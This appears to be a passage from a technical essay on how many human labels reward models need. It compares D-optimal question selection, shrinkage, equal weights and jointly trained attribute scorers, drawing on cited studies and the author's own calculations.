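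Weighing designs can leave some objects off the balance. In *Some Optimum Weighing Designs*, Raghavarao marks these objects with 0 and uses 1 and −1 for objects in the two pans. In a good design of this kind, every object is on the balance equally often, and the other objects' weights cancel when one object's weight is estimated. For reward weights, a 0 means that the two answers match on that attribute. Real answers seldom match exactly, but an annotator can compare short descriptions of two answers that list only the attributes on which they differ.

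Annotators may also cope with a long list of attributes by ignoring most of them. Someone who compares two answers on 50 attributes might consider only the five that stand out. The estimates of the other 45 weights will then be close to zero, and more labels won't correct them. To check for this, researchers can ask annotators a few questions about single attributes and see whether the replies agree with the fitted weights.

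### Correlated attributes

Questions that vary many attributes can still fail to separate their effects. In the earlier example, the differences in accuracy and detail had a correlation of 0.8, which made the summed variance 2.8 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

Suppose all d attribute differences have variance 1 and every two of them have correlation ρ. With numerical replies, the summed squared error is

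(σ²/n) × [(d − 1)/(1 − ρ) + 1/(1 + (d − 1)ρ)]

For large d, this is about σ²d/(n(1 − ρ)). With 50 attributes, 1,000 labels, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the exact value is 0.245, about five times the 0.05 for uncorrelated attributes. If ρ stays at 0.8 as the number of attributes grows, it still scales as d/n.

But the correlation may rise as designers add attributes. If they split politeness into tone, tact, warmth and so on, each new attribute could be closer to the existing ones. If 1 − ρ falls in proportion to 1/d, the total error in the weights grows as d²/n again, even though every label informs every weight. The average prediction error for answers like those in the data is still σ²d/n. The large errors are in combinations such as the tact weight minus the warmth weight, which matter only if the system encounters answers that are tactful but cold.

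In the extreme case, an attribute is the same for both answers in every pair, so no comparison reveals its weight. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives an example with three attributes, two of which describe only the prompt. Requiring the weights to add up to zero, as some theorems do, still leaves one of those two weights free to take any value.

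Comparing answers to different prompts can reveal such weights. Shen and colleagues found that, in most cases, comparisons across prompts made learning more efficient for every selection method they tested. However, their labels came from existing reward models instead of people, who may find it harder to compare a good recipe with a good poem than to compare two recipes.

### Choosing questions by D-optimal design

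A project with a large pool of possible pairs can choose the ones likely to give the most information. Several papers on reward models do this with D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix. Liu and colleagues explain that a larger determinant reduces the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region around the estimate that probably contains the true weights. Other papers pick the pairs for which the current model's predictions are most uncertain.

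D-optimal design minimises the ellipsoid's volume, which depends on the product of the variances along its axes, whereas A-optimal design minimises their sum. A third criterion, G-optimality, minimises the variance of predictions for new options. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because it doesn't require inverting the information matrix or listing the options to predict. A Hadamard pattern is both A-optimal and D-optimal for a pan balance, but the two criteria can lead to different designs when the pool of pairs is limited.

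Liu and colleagues choose questions one after another by repeating four steps:

1. Use the current weights to calculate how much information each candidate question would add.
2. Select the question that would make the determinant largest.
3. Ask an annotator that question.
4. Fit the weights again with the new answer included.

Adding a question with query vector x multiplies the determinant of the current information matrix M by 1 + p(1 − p) × xᵀM⁻¹x. The term xᵀM⁻¹x is the variance of the predicted reward difference. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers are hard to predict and whose reward difference is still uncertain.

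These two conditions are different. Two nearly identical answers are almost tied, but comparing them reveals little because their query vector is close to zero. In the accuracy and detail example, the variance of the predicted reward difference is nine times as large for the rarer kind of pair, so the next question should compare a pair of that kind.

The method can also choose annotators. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a rationality β for each topic, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. This multiplies the information in a choice by β²p(1 − p). They prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. If two answers differ by 5 units of reward, an annotator with β = 2 almost always picks the better one, and β²p(1 − p) is about 0.0002. For an annotator with β = 0.5 it is 0.0175, almost a hundred times as much, because the frequency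 of this annotator's mistakes reveals the size of the difference.

Choosing one question at a time is slow when annotators work in large batches. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) instead choose the whole set of questions before anyone labels it. They compute how often to ask about each pair, then fit the weights once from the labels. They prove an upper bound on how far the resulting choices fall short of the best ones, and a lower bound that matches it up to constants and logarithmic factors.

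Scheid and colleagues leave p(1 − p) out of the calculation because no labels are available at that stage. Liu and colleagues object that the resulting design is not guaranteed to be optimal. Under the assumptions of Scheid and colleagues, reward differences never exceed 2, so p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25. Leaving it out therefore changes the estimated relative information of two questions by a factor of at most 2.4. The omission could matter much more if reward differences grow as √d.

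### Results in reward modelling

Active selection has produced large gains in simulations. Liu and colleagues simulated 20 annotators, 10,000 candidate comparisons and a reward with five weights, and allowed 1,000 labels. The table gives the average length of the error vector.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random questions and annotators | 3.30 |
| D-optimal annotators, random questions | 2.16 |
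| Questions chosen without p(1 − p), random annotators | 1.84 |
| D-optimal questions, random annotators | 1.48 |
| D-optimal questions and annotators | 1.25 |

If errors fall as 1/√n, random selection would need about five times as many labels to match D-optimal selection of questions, and about seven times as many to match D-optimal selection of both questions and annotators. But the true weight vector has a length of 1.12, and even the best method's average error is larger than that. Selecting 50 questions at a time instead of one raised the best method's error from 1.25 to 1.29 and cut its computing time from about 1,000 seconds to 28.

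Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods with three language models and two datasets of prompts. In each round, the methods chose from 22,500 possible pairs, formed from ten responses to each of 500 prompts. The reward model was a neural network, and the numbers in its last hidden layer served as the attributes in the D-optimal calculation. D-optimal selection gave more accurate rankings and more stable results than the other methods, which included choosing the pairs closest to a tie, choosing the pairs furthest from a tie, and maximising the determinant without the factor p(1 − p). D-optimal selection also improved when the researchers refitted the model after smaller batches of labels.

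Those labels came from existing reward models, each of which applies a single fixed reward. Human labels have given weaker results. Liu and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset in which many people scored responses from language models. They converted the scores into 42,306 comparisons, and each method selected 5,000 labels from the training portion, fewer than two for each of the reward's 3,072 weights. Each fitted reward model then picked the response it scored highest among two to four responses to each question. The table gives the average human score of those picks.

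| Method | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal questions and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| D-optimal annotators, random questions | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Random questions and annotators | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| D-optimal questions, random annotators | 68.4 | 68.4 |

Choosing only the questions gave worse picks than random selection for both batch sizes, and beat random selection in only 4 of 18 comparisons across 9 RewardBench categories and the two batch sizes. Choosing questions and annotators together beat random selection in 17 of the 18, so the benefit may have depended on knowing whom to ask. To know that, a project also has to estimate the annotators' rationality from preference data.

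*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared active and random questions for five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty. The comparison covered 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, with 60 questions each. The active versions picked the question with the largest expected information gain. According to Shen and colleagues, this criterion is closely related to D-optimality, because shrinking the determinant of the weights' covariance also reduces uncertainty when the weights are normally distributed.

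With synthetic labels, active questions clearly helped three of the five methods and did not help a fourth. They gave Zhou and Biyik's own method only a small, statistically uncertain improvement (p = 0.077). That method tracks uncertainty in 200 combinations of the network's parameters, and it learned well even from random questions. With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the five methods did better with active questions than with random ones, and none predicted the human choices well.

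Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a model of a single person's reward can't capture. Active selection could make that problem worse. A question may look informative because the weight estimates are uncertain, but if people disagree about the answer, more labels would reveal little about the average weights. Before relying on active selection, a project could use part of its feedback budget for random questions. It could then fit one model to those answers and another to the actively selected ones, and compare the two on held-out human labels.

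## Shrinking the estimates, or using equal weights

Besides asking better questions, a project can get more information out of the labels it already has by not estimating every weight separately. If 49 of 50 weights seem to lie between 0.7 and 1.3, an estimate of 1.8 for the last one is probably too high, even though the labels used to estimate the other 49 did not involve it. The figures below are our own calculations unless we name a source.

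### Pulling each estimate towards the mean

Shrinkage moves every estimate part of the way towards a common value. In the running example, each separate estimate ŵ_j has variance τ² = σ²d/n. Suppose the true weights vary around a mean of 1 with variance V, and the project knows both numbers. If it keeps only a fraction b of each estimate's distance from the mean, the new estimate is

1 + b(ŵ_j − 1)

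and its expected squared error is

(1 − b)²V + b²τ²

The first term is the squared bias, averaged over the weights, and the second is the noise that remains. Keeping less of the distance raises the first and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when b = V/(V + τ²), and for all d weights together it is then

total error = d × Vτ²/(V + τ²)

The table uses V = 0.04, which puts most of the true weights between 0.6 and 1.4.

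| Attributes (d) | Fraction kept (b) | Separate estimates | Shrinkage | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

In the last column, every weight is 1 and the labels are ignored, so the error is dV. A team that didn't know the common value could estimate it from all 1,000 labels, which would raise the total error for 50 attributes only from 2.0 to about 2.01.

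Separate estimates and equal weights are equally accurate when τ² = V, which happens at d = nV/σ², or 40 attributes. There, shrinkage has half the error of either. With fewer attributes, shrinkage reduces the error of separate estimates by less than half, so its total error still grows roughly as d²/n. With many more attributes, its total error approaches dV, which grows only in proportion to d. For 200 attributes, the total errors are 40 for separate estimates, 8 for equal weights and 6.7 for shrinkage.

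The turning point depends heavily on V. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.2, V is 0.25 and the quadratic growth continues to about 250 attributes. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it stops at about 10.

Sharing information between weights helps far more when the weights get smaller as the list of attributes grows. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and the weights still vary by about 20% of their average. V then falls in proportion to 1/d, and equal weights become more accurate than separate estimates at about six attributes. With 50 attributes, the summed squared error is about 0.04 for equal weights and 2.5 for separate estimates. When the options form a ball, choosing with equal weights obtains 98% of the attainable reward, compared with 53.5% for separate estimates.

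### When the mean and the spread are unknown

In practice nobody knows V, but a project can estimate it from the variance of the estimated weights. Noise raises that variance from V to V + τ². In the example with 50 attributes, the estimates have a variance of about 0.09. The project knows that noise contributes 0.05 of this, so it can infer that the true weights have a variance of about 0.04.

The James-Stein estimator does this in one step. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that separate estimates are not the best way to minimise the total squared error when there are three or more of them, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a formula that does better. Their version shrinks towards zero. A later version shrinks towards the mean m of the estimates and needs at least four weights:

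m + (1 − (d − 3)τ²/S)(ŵ_j − m)

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the estimates from m. If the noise is normally distributed, independent and equally large for every weight, this formula has a lower expected total error than separate estimates whatever the true weights are.

That guarantee holds even if the weights are unrelated. When they are far apart, S is large, the factor in front is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move, so there is almost no gain. This is why shrinkage doesn't contradict the proofs that no estimator beats the d²/n rate in the worst case. When the weights are equal, shrinkage reduces the total error from dτ² to 3τ², or from 2.5 to 0.15 with 50 attributes.

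Having to estimate the mean and the spread raises the expected totals only slightly. If the true weights are normally distributed with V = 0.04, the totals are 0.024, 0.29 and 1.2 for the three list lengths, compared with 0.022, 0.27 and 1.1 when the project knows both numbers.

Weights fitted to comparisons usually have unequal and correlated errors, so they need a more general method that moves the noisier estimates further. The blog post *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, which shares its title with a well-known paper on equal weights, sketches a Bayesian version. It writes each coefficient as a common factor times its own multiplier, and assumes the multipliers are normally distributed around 1 with a small standard deviation, such as 0.2. If the common factor is 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 corresponds to the V of 0.04 in the table. The post's author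 had not tried the idea.

If most weights are close to zero, it makes more sense to shrink the estimates towards zero than towards their mean. Yao and colleagues trained only the 2,048 weights in the last layer of a reward model. Adding a penalty on the weights' absolute values raised accuracy by at least 3% and left about 4% to 8% of the weights non-zero.

### Predicting with equal weights

Errors in the weights often have little effect on the ranking of options. With 50 uncorrelated attributes of equal spread and V = 0.04, separate estimates achieve 97.7% of the possible improvement over picking at random, equal weights achieve 98.1%, and shrinkage achieves 98.9%. Psychologists noticed long ago how little the exact weights matter, and some concluded that estimating them is seldom worthwhile.

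Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared equal weights with regression, which chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Before using equal weights, someone has to orient each attribute so that a higher value predicts a better outcome, and then standardise the scales. Without standardising, adding test scores of 500 to 800 to grade averages of 3 to 4 would give the grades almost no effect on the total.

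The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The column for new cases shows how regression weights did on cases that weren't used to fit them.

| Outcome | Cases | Attributes | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
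| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Assigned values of ellipses | not given | 3 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights did better on both groups of students and clearly worse on the patients, the largest sample. (Dawes lists the same 90 students' grades twice because two groups of people tried to predict them.) In the ellipse experiment, the value was a sum of products of size, eccentricity and greyness. No weighted sum of the three attributes can reproduce that exactly, but equal weights still reached 0.97.

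Even random weights did fairly well. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of weights for each dataset, with fixed signs but random sizes, and the resulting predictions of grades had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades. Two weighted sums of the same variables tend to be highly correlated when their weights have matching signs. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8.

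Getting the signs right takes few labels. With noise of σ = 1, six labels about a weight of 1 give the wrong sign less than 1% of the time, so 300 labels would be enough to estimate the signs of 50 such weights. A wrong sign does a lot of harm when there are few attributes. With five equally important attributes, reversing one sign lowers the correlation with the true reward from 1 to 0.6.

How well equal weights work also depends on which attributes are included. If the three attributes that HelpSteer2's developers used in their reward were uncorrelated and had equal variance, an equally weighted sum of them would have a correlation of 0.98 with that reward. Including the complexity and verbosity attributes in the sum, which the developers left out, would lower the correlation to 0.76.

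Dawes argues that people are good at choosing attributes and knowing whether each one counts for or against, but bad at combining them. That would suggest asking people which attributes matter instead of how much. However, his datasets had an outcome to predict, such as a grade, that didn't depend on anyone's opinion about how to combine the attributes. A reward function is supposed to represent what people value, and the success of equal weights at predicting grades doesn't show that people value accuracy and courtesy equally.

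### The critical sample size

Regression needs enough data before its weights beat equal ones. Dawes gives a rule of thumb of 15 or 20 observations per attribute. Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, derive a more exact condition. Let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that the best weights explain in the whole population, and R²_equal the share that equal weights explain. Fitting k weights instead of one common weight adds k − 1 parameters, and in their inequality regression predicts better if

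R² − R²_equal > (1 − R²)(k − 1)/n

The left-hand side is the squared bias from using equal weights, and the right-hand side is the extra variance from fitting the others. Solving for n gives the critical sample size:

n* = (k − 1)(1 − R²)/(R² − R²_equal)

Equal weights predict better than estimated weights when the sample is smaller than a critical size, n*. This critical size is larger when the outcome is harder to predict, when the true weights are more alike, and when there are more attributes.

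Weights predict the cases used to fit them better than they predict new ones, so Hagerty and Srinivasan recommend the adjusted R², which corrects for this. n* is then about 90 for the grades in Dawes's table. Setting some students aside for testing leaves fewer than 90 for the fit, so equal weights should do slightly better, and they did. For the patients n* is also about 90, far below the 861 in the sample, and regression did much better. For the faculty ratings n* is about 30, and the regression weights were fitted to half of the 111 students, so regression should have won, but equal weights were ahead by 0.48 to 0.38. That could be chance, since a correlation measured on 55 students has a typical error of about 0.1.

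Hagerty and Srinivasan also express the rule through the F statistic, which compares the improvement from fitting separate weights with the improvement expected from noise alone. They recommend separate weights only when F exceeds 2 − m/n, where m is the number of parameters in the simpler model, so the threshold is close to 2 for large samples. In the running example, F is roughly the variance of the estimated weights divided by τ², which is 9 with 5 attributes, 3 with 20 and 1.8 with 50. It falls to 2 at 40 attributes, where equal weights overtake separate estimates in the first table.

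A conventional significance test is a poor way to choose between estimated and equal weights. With 50 attributes and 1,000 labels, the test rejects equal weights at the 5% level when F exceeds about 1.4. When F is between 1.4 and 2, the test correctly rejects equal weights, but they still predict better because the estimated weights are too noisy.

Psychologists disagreed in the 1970s about when to use equal weights. Wainer (1976) reports in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that Einhorn and Hogarth had shown in 1975 that equal weights are easy to find, resist outliers and often predict new cases better than regression. However, he says they did not support equal weights when the sample is large enough to reject the hypothesis that the true weights are equal. Wainer recommends equal weights even when the exact weights are known. He considers k uncorrelated, standardised attributes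 with true coefficients spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces every coefficient with 0.5. He calculates the expected loss as k/96 of the outcome's variance, but correcting an error in his calculation gives k/48, or about 2% per attribute.

The loss is still modest when doubled, but the patients in Dawes's table are a counterexample to the broader claim. Equal weights explained 12% of the variance in their diagnoses and regression explained 21%, so Einhorn and Hogarth's advice was better with a large sample.

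Elections provide very small samples. *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors* (Graefe, 2015) replaced the regression weights in nine published models of US presidential elections with equal weights. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, equal weights had a lower error for six of the nine models, and the average error fell by 5%. Combining all 27 variables from the nine models with equal weights gave an average error of 1.3 percentage points, 48% lower than the typical regression model and 29% lower than the best one.

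Most of that larger gain must come from including more variables, since equal weights alone gained 5%. Regression can't determine 27 weights from ten elections, so equal weights made the longer list usable. But forecasters probably chose many of the variables because those variables had predicted earlier elections, which would make the gain look larger than it is.

Simulation studies have reached conflicting conclusions about simple weights. In 2004, Dana and Dawes concluded that social scientists should almost always weight predictors equally or by their correlation with the outcome. *Simpler Isn't Better*, a partial replication from Vanderbilt University, found that these weights can perform quite differently when the simulations cover only conditions plausible for social science. It recommends ordinary regression except in the rare case of strong prior knowledge about how the model's parameters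 are related. Results can differ between simulations because the critical sample size depends on the assumed spread of the true weights, so changing that assumption can change which method performs better. Shrinkage estimates the spread from the data, which avoids a choice between equal weights and ordinary regression.

### Attributes that trade off against each other

Equal weights work best when the attributes are positively correlated, as test scores and grades are. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that attributes are normally negatively correlated in real decisions. Anyone can reject an option that is worse than another in every respect, and among the options that remain, being better on one attribute means being worse on another.

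For two standardised attributes with correlation ρ and true weights w and 1 − w, the squared correlation between the true reward and the equally weighted sum is

(1 + ρ) / (2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − ρ))

If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the attributes are uncorrelated, equal weights explain 80% of the variance in the true reward. They explain only 12.4% in McClelland's simulation of options spread along a quarter circle, where ρ is −0.93. The two attributes nearly cancel there, so their equally weighted sum is almost the same for every option. For such options, ignoring the less important attribute is better than using equal weights once the larger weight exceeds 0.58.

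This objection applies to one of Dawes's own examples. In 1974, Denver was choosing ammunition for its police, and the sides could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. Researchers weighted the criteria equally and found a bullet that all sides accepted. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. McClelland reports a correlation of −0.98 between the bullets' stopping power and their safety. If one criterion had deserved three times the weight of the other, equal weights would have explained only about 4% of the variance in the true scores. Equal weights settled the dispute, but they may not have picked the bullet that best matched the city's priorities.

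Correlations exaggerate the harm, though. As McClelland himself points out, the aim is to make a decision, not to produce a set of scores. On the quarter circle, the option that scores highest under equal weights still gives 89% of the attainable reward when the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The low correlation comes mostly from options near the two ends of the curve, which equal weights rank badly but don't choose.

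### A test with diminishing returns

Investors face a problem like that of the planner with logarithmic welfare. They divide money among N assets to get a high expected return with little variance, and as they add to one holding, the extra risk eventually outweighs the extra return. In the standard method, they estimate the assets' expected returns and covariances from past data, then calculate the best division. The simple alternative is to put 1/N of the money into each asset.

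In 2009, DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 portfolio rules that estimate weights from data. Across seven datasets, none was consistently better on new data than equal weights (1/N). Several of the rules were designed to reduce estimation error, so shrinking the estimates doesn't guarantee an advantage over equal weights. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, quote estimates that such rules would need around 3,000 months of data (250 years) to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, replicated the comparison and also found equal weights hard to beat.

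Both requirements come to 120 months per asset, and the second-order loss explains why they are proportional to the number of assets, N. If only the expected returns are uncertain, estimating them from T months of data lowers the investor's objective by N/(2γT) on average, where γ is the investor's risk aversion. The best portfolio's advantage over equal weights doesn't depend on T. So if that advantage stays about the same as N grows, the break-even T is proportional to N. The loss follows the d/n rate because each month supplies a return for every asset, like a form with a question about every attribute. If investors could observe only one asset per month, the requirement would grow as N².

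The number of labels a reward weight needs can't be inferred from the 120 months per asset. A stock's monthly return typically varies by several times its average, whereas a single label in the running example has an error about as large as the weight. With V = 0.04, separate estimates in that example start to outperform equal weights at 25 labels per weight.

### Fitted weights for rubrics

Developers now often train language models with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model, the judge, checks one at a time. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested whether fitted weights improve on equal ones. Each question came with four responses and six criteria. Two "hard" criteria had an official weight of 3, and four "soft" ones had an official weight of 1. They used 417 questions to fit a small network that outputs a weight for each criterion,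 then tested it on 521 others. They counted how often the total scores put the four responses in exactly the right order.

The test covered ten settings, which combined two judges with five ways of converting their answers into scores. On average, equal weights ranked 71.1% of the questions correctly, official weights 71.3% and fitted weights 72.5%. Fitted weights beat equal weights in nine settings and lost by one question in the tenth. However, all ten settings use the same test questions, so their results are not independent, and Fan and colleagues warn that fitted weights are prone to overfitting.

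The official weights define the correct order in this test, so they would have ranked every question correctly if the judges had made no mistakes. Surprisingly, with imperfect judges they were worse than equal weights in four settings and the same in two. A judge may separate good from bad responses by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another, so a criterion's influence depends on that margin as well as on its weight. Even without learning the scorers, which the next section covers, the best weights for noisy scores differ from the true ones.

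Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same margin lowered one judge's share of correctly ordered questions from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a narrow margin also magnifies the errors on that criterion. Standardising attributes carries a similar risk. If nearly all responses are coherent, standardising coherence turns tiny and perhaps accidental differences into large ones.

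Fitting the weights was close to a form of shrinkage. Training started from equal weights, and Fan and colleagues chose the regularisation and the number of training steps by cross-validation. Stopping early keeps the weights near their starting point, so the result supports a compromise between equal and freely fitted weights more than it supports free fitting.

It also provides little evidence about human feedback budgets. The labels come from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o decided whether each response met each criterion. The 417 training questions alone have about 10,000 labels. When humans checked 600 decisions, weighted agreement with GPT-4o was 90.9%, and most disagreements were on soft criteria such as completeness and clarity. Xie and colleagues describe the labels as a reference target,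 not human ground truth.

### Attributes with unusual weights

Shrinkage reduces the total error but makes some individual estimates worse. It pulls extreme estimates toward the mean because they are probably due to noise, which is a mistake when the true weight really is extreme. Suppose one of the 50 attributes in the running example, perhaps a warning about dangerous drug interactions, has a true weight of 2 while the others are near 1. Shrinkage keeps 44% of the distance from the mean, so the estimate averages 1.44. Its expected squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.05 for a separate estimate. A planner with logarithmic welfare would give that attribute about 28% too little.

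Shrinkage increases the error for any attribute whose true weight differs from the mean by more than √(2V + τ²). With 50 attributes, this threshold is 0.36, and about 7% of the weights are further than that from the mean if they are normally distributed. Using equal weights distorts these weights even more, because it treats a weight of 2 as 1.

The direction of the error matters as well as its size. A separate estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but shrinkage, on average, gives too little weight to unusually important attributes and too much to unusually unimportant ones. People who depend on an undervalued attribute are worse off every time the system makes a choice.

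A project can limit this bias by capping how far shrinkage moves any estimate. If no estimate moves by more than its typical error of 0.22, the estimate for the attribute with a weight of 2 averages about 1.78, and its expected squared error falls from 0.32 to about 0.10. Estimates near the mean shrink as before, so most of the reduction in total error remains.

Designers can also shrink each attribute's weight towards the mean of its group, such as safety or style, or exempt any attribute they have reason to think is exceptional. They should decide this before looking at the estimates. If they exempt the attributes with the highest estimated weights, they will often exempt the ones whose weights are most overestimated.

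## When the attribute scorers must be learned too

So far we have treated every attribute score as exact. In practice, a program has to learn from labelled examples what an accurate or courteous answer looks like, and this usually takes far more labels than estimating the weights does. The figures below are our calculations unless we name a source.

### Counting the coefficients

Suppose a language model turns each answer into p numbers, called features, and each attribute scorer is a weighted sum of those features. Learning d scorers then means estimating dp coefficients. LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 features, so 50 attributes require 204,800 coefficients, compared with 50 reward weights.

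The scorers may all depend on the same r combinations of features, called a shared representation. The program then needs rp numbers to define the combinations and rd numbers for how the scorers use them, or r(p + d) in total. With r = 5, the 50 scorers need 20,730 numbers, about a tenth as many as separate scorers would need. The reduction is large only if r is much smaller than the number of attributes. Five scorers that share four combinations still need 16,404 numbers, compared with 20,480 for separate ones.

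If we fit separate scorers by least squares, each to the same number of ratings, the average squared error of the predicted scores is σ² times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of ratings. This formula is also a rough guide for shared scorers. The table shows the number of ratings needed for an average squared error of 0.1 when σ = 1.

| What the project estimates | Numbers to estimate | Ratings needed |
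|---|---|---|
| 50 reward weights | 50 | 500 |
| 50 scorers, shared representation (r = 5) | 20,730 | 207,300 |
| 50 separate scorers | 204,800 | 2,048,000 |

Separate scorers have a total error of σ²d²p/n across all attributes, the d²/n rate with an extra factor of p. With a shared representation, the total is about σ²dr(p + d)/n, which grows only linearly in d when r is fixed and d is much smaller than p.

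If annotators rate each answer on all 50 attributes, two million ratings require 40,960 answers. However, an annotator who likes an answer may rate it too highly on everything, and then the errors in their ratings of that answer are not independent.

The count can be much too high or much too low. It treats all 4,096 features as equally important, but if answers differ mainly in a few hundred combinations of them, a regularised scorer needs far fewer labels. The count can be too low because developers often train the language model along with the scorers, which changes the features and involves adjusting billions of parameters. The count also assumes that a weighted sum of the features can express the attribute. If it can't, some error remains however many labels the project collects.

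Better weights don't remove errors in the scorers. If five attributes each have a weight of 1, and their scorers make independent errors with an average squared size of 0.1 each, the predicted reward of an answer has an expected squared error of 0.5 even if every weight is correct.

A project that needs only an overall reward may not need separate scorers. When the scorers are linear and the reward weights are fixed, the total reward is a weighted sum of the p features. It has 4,096 coefficients regardless of the number of attributes, and developers can fit them to plain comparisons. Separate scorers are useful if ratings are more informative than choices, if the weights should vary from prompt to prompt, or if people want to inspect and adjust the individual scores.

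### How two models from 2024 used their labels

HelpSteer2 put nearly all its human effort into the scorers. It collected three ratings of about 20,000 responses on each of five attributes, or about 300,000 ratings in total. With 8,192 features, as in LLaMA 70B, five separate scorers have 40,960 coefficients, so the formula gives an average squared error of about 0.14 times the noise in a rating. This estimate is rough because the developers also trained the language model itself.

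ArmoRM, another reward model from 2024, used more labels for the weights than for the scorers. According to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, its developers trained the scorers on about 585,000 rated samples. They then used about a million samples to train a gating network, which assigns a weight to each attribute for each prompt. It might give correctness more weight for a medical question than for a request for a poem.

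Weights that vary by prompt are much harder to estimate than fixed ones. Even a gating network linear in 4,096 features would have 20,480 coefficients for five attributes, as many as the scorers have.

### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Comparisons are easier to collect than ratings on several attributes, so *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses both to train one model. A language model produces the features, and two sets of coefficients use them. One set gives an overall score, and the other gives a score for each attribute. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

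−log σ(overall score of the chosen answer − overall score of the rejected answer) + squared error of the predicted ratings

Here σ( ) is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, and each loss is an average over its own dataset. The two datasets don't have to contain the same prompts or answers.

The table gives scores on RewardBench, where random guessing scores about 50. "Alone" means the researchers trained the scorer on only its own kind of label. The attribute score is the unweighted mean over the attributes.

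| Base model | Comparisons | Rated responses | Attribute score, alone | Attribute score, joint | Overall score, alone | Overall score, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 20,000, by humans | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 240,000, by GPT | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 20,000, by humans | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 240,000, by GPT | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |

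Joint training improved both scores in every row, but the joint models were also trained on more labels. Comparing different rows is more useful for planning a feedback budget. For both base models on this benchmark, adding 20,000 human-rated responses to 40,000 comparisons gave a better overall score than increasing the comparisons to 400,000 (71.0 against 68.2, and 77.8 against 76.3).

Some of the benefit may not depend on extra labels. In a smaller test with a 3B Llama model, the researchers derived the comparisons from the ratings, so the joint model had no new human judgements. Its attribute score still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2, and from 50.0 to 56.3 with the GPT ratings. But the starting scores were no better than guessing, so the gains may show only that the original training method had failed.

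The choice of weights also mattered. For the Mistral model trained on the smaller datasets, replacing the plain mean with a gating network raised the attribute score from 79.9 to 89.0. This gain over equal weights is much larger than the one in the previous section's rubric experiment. Equal weights were a poor choice here if the mean includes verbosity and complexity, which HelpSteer2's developers gave zero weight. The paper doesn't test fixed weights fitted to the same comparisons, so the gain may come from dropping unhelpful attributes rather than from varying the weights by prompt.

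With the gating network, the 7B model scored 89.0, slightly above the 88.8 of a 70B model trained on HelpSteer2, though the larger model did not have the extra 40,000 comparisons. An 8B version matched ArmoRM's 90.4 with about a sixteenth of the data, but it also used a newer base model and a different set of comparisons, so joint training can't explain all of the reduction in data.

The paper's main theoretical argument is that both kinds of label depend on the same features, so both provide information about the parameters that produce those features. Adding one information matrix to another cannot increase the variance of the estimates, so with many labels neither score should get worse. The paper claims that both get strictly better, but its proof shows extra information in only one direction and then assumes it in all of them. It also assumes that a single set of features is right for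 both tasks. If it isn't, the second dataset adds bias, which the theorem leaves out.

By another theorem, the mean attribute score is at least c times the overall score, minus a constant ε. The theorem is meant to explain why the overall score alone works nearly as well as both scores together. The guarantee is weak because ε doesn't shrink with more labels and may be larger than the differences between answers' scores. The proof also assumes fixed features, so it would apply equally to scorers trained one after the other.

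The researchers also tried training separate models for the overall score and the attribute scores and combining their outputs. They used the combined score to pick the best of up to 405 answers, with Gemma 2B as the base model and prompts unlike the training data. A larger reward model, used as the judge, scored these picks lower than those made with the overall score alone. Adding attributes can therefore make a reward worse if their scorers are poor, even when the attributes are relevant.

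### Human ratings and GPT ratings

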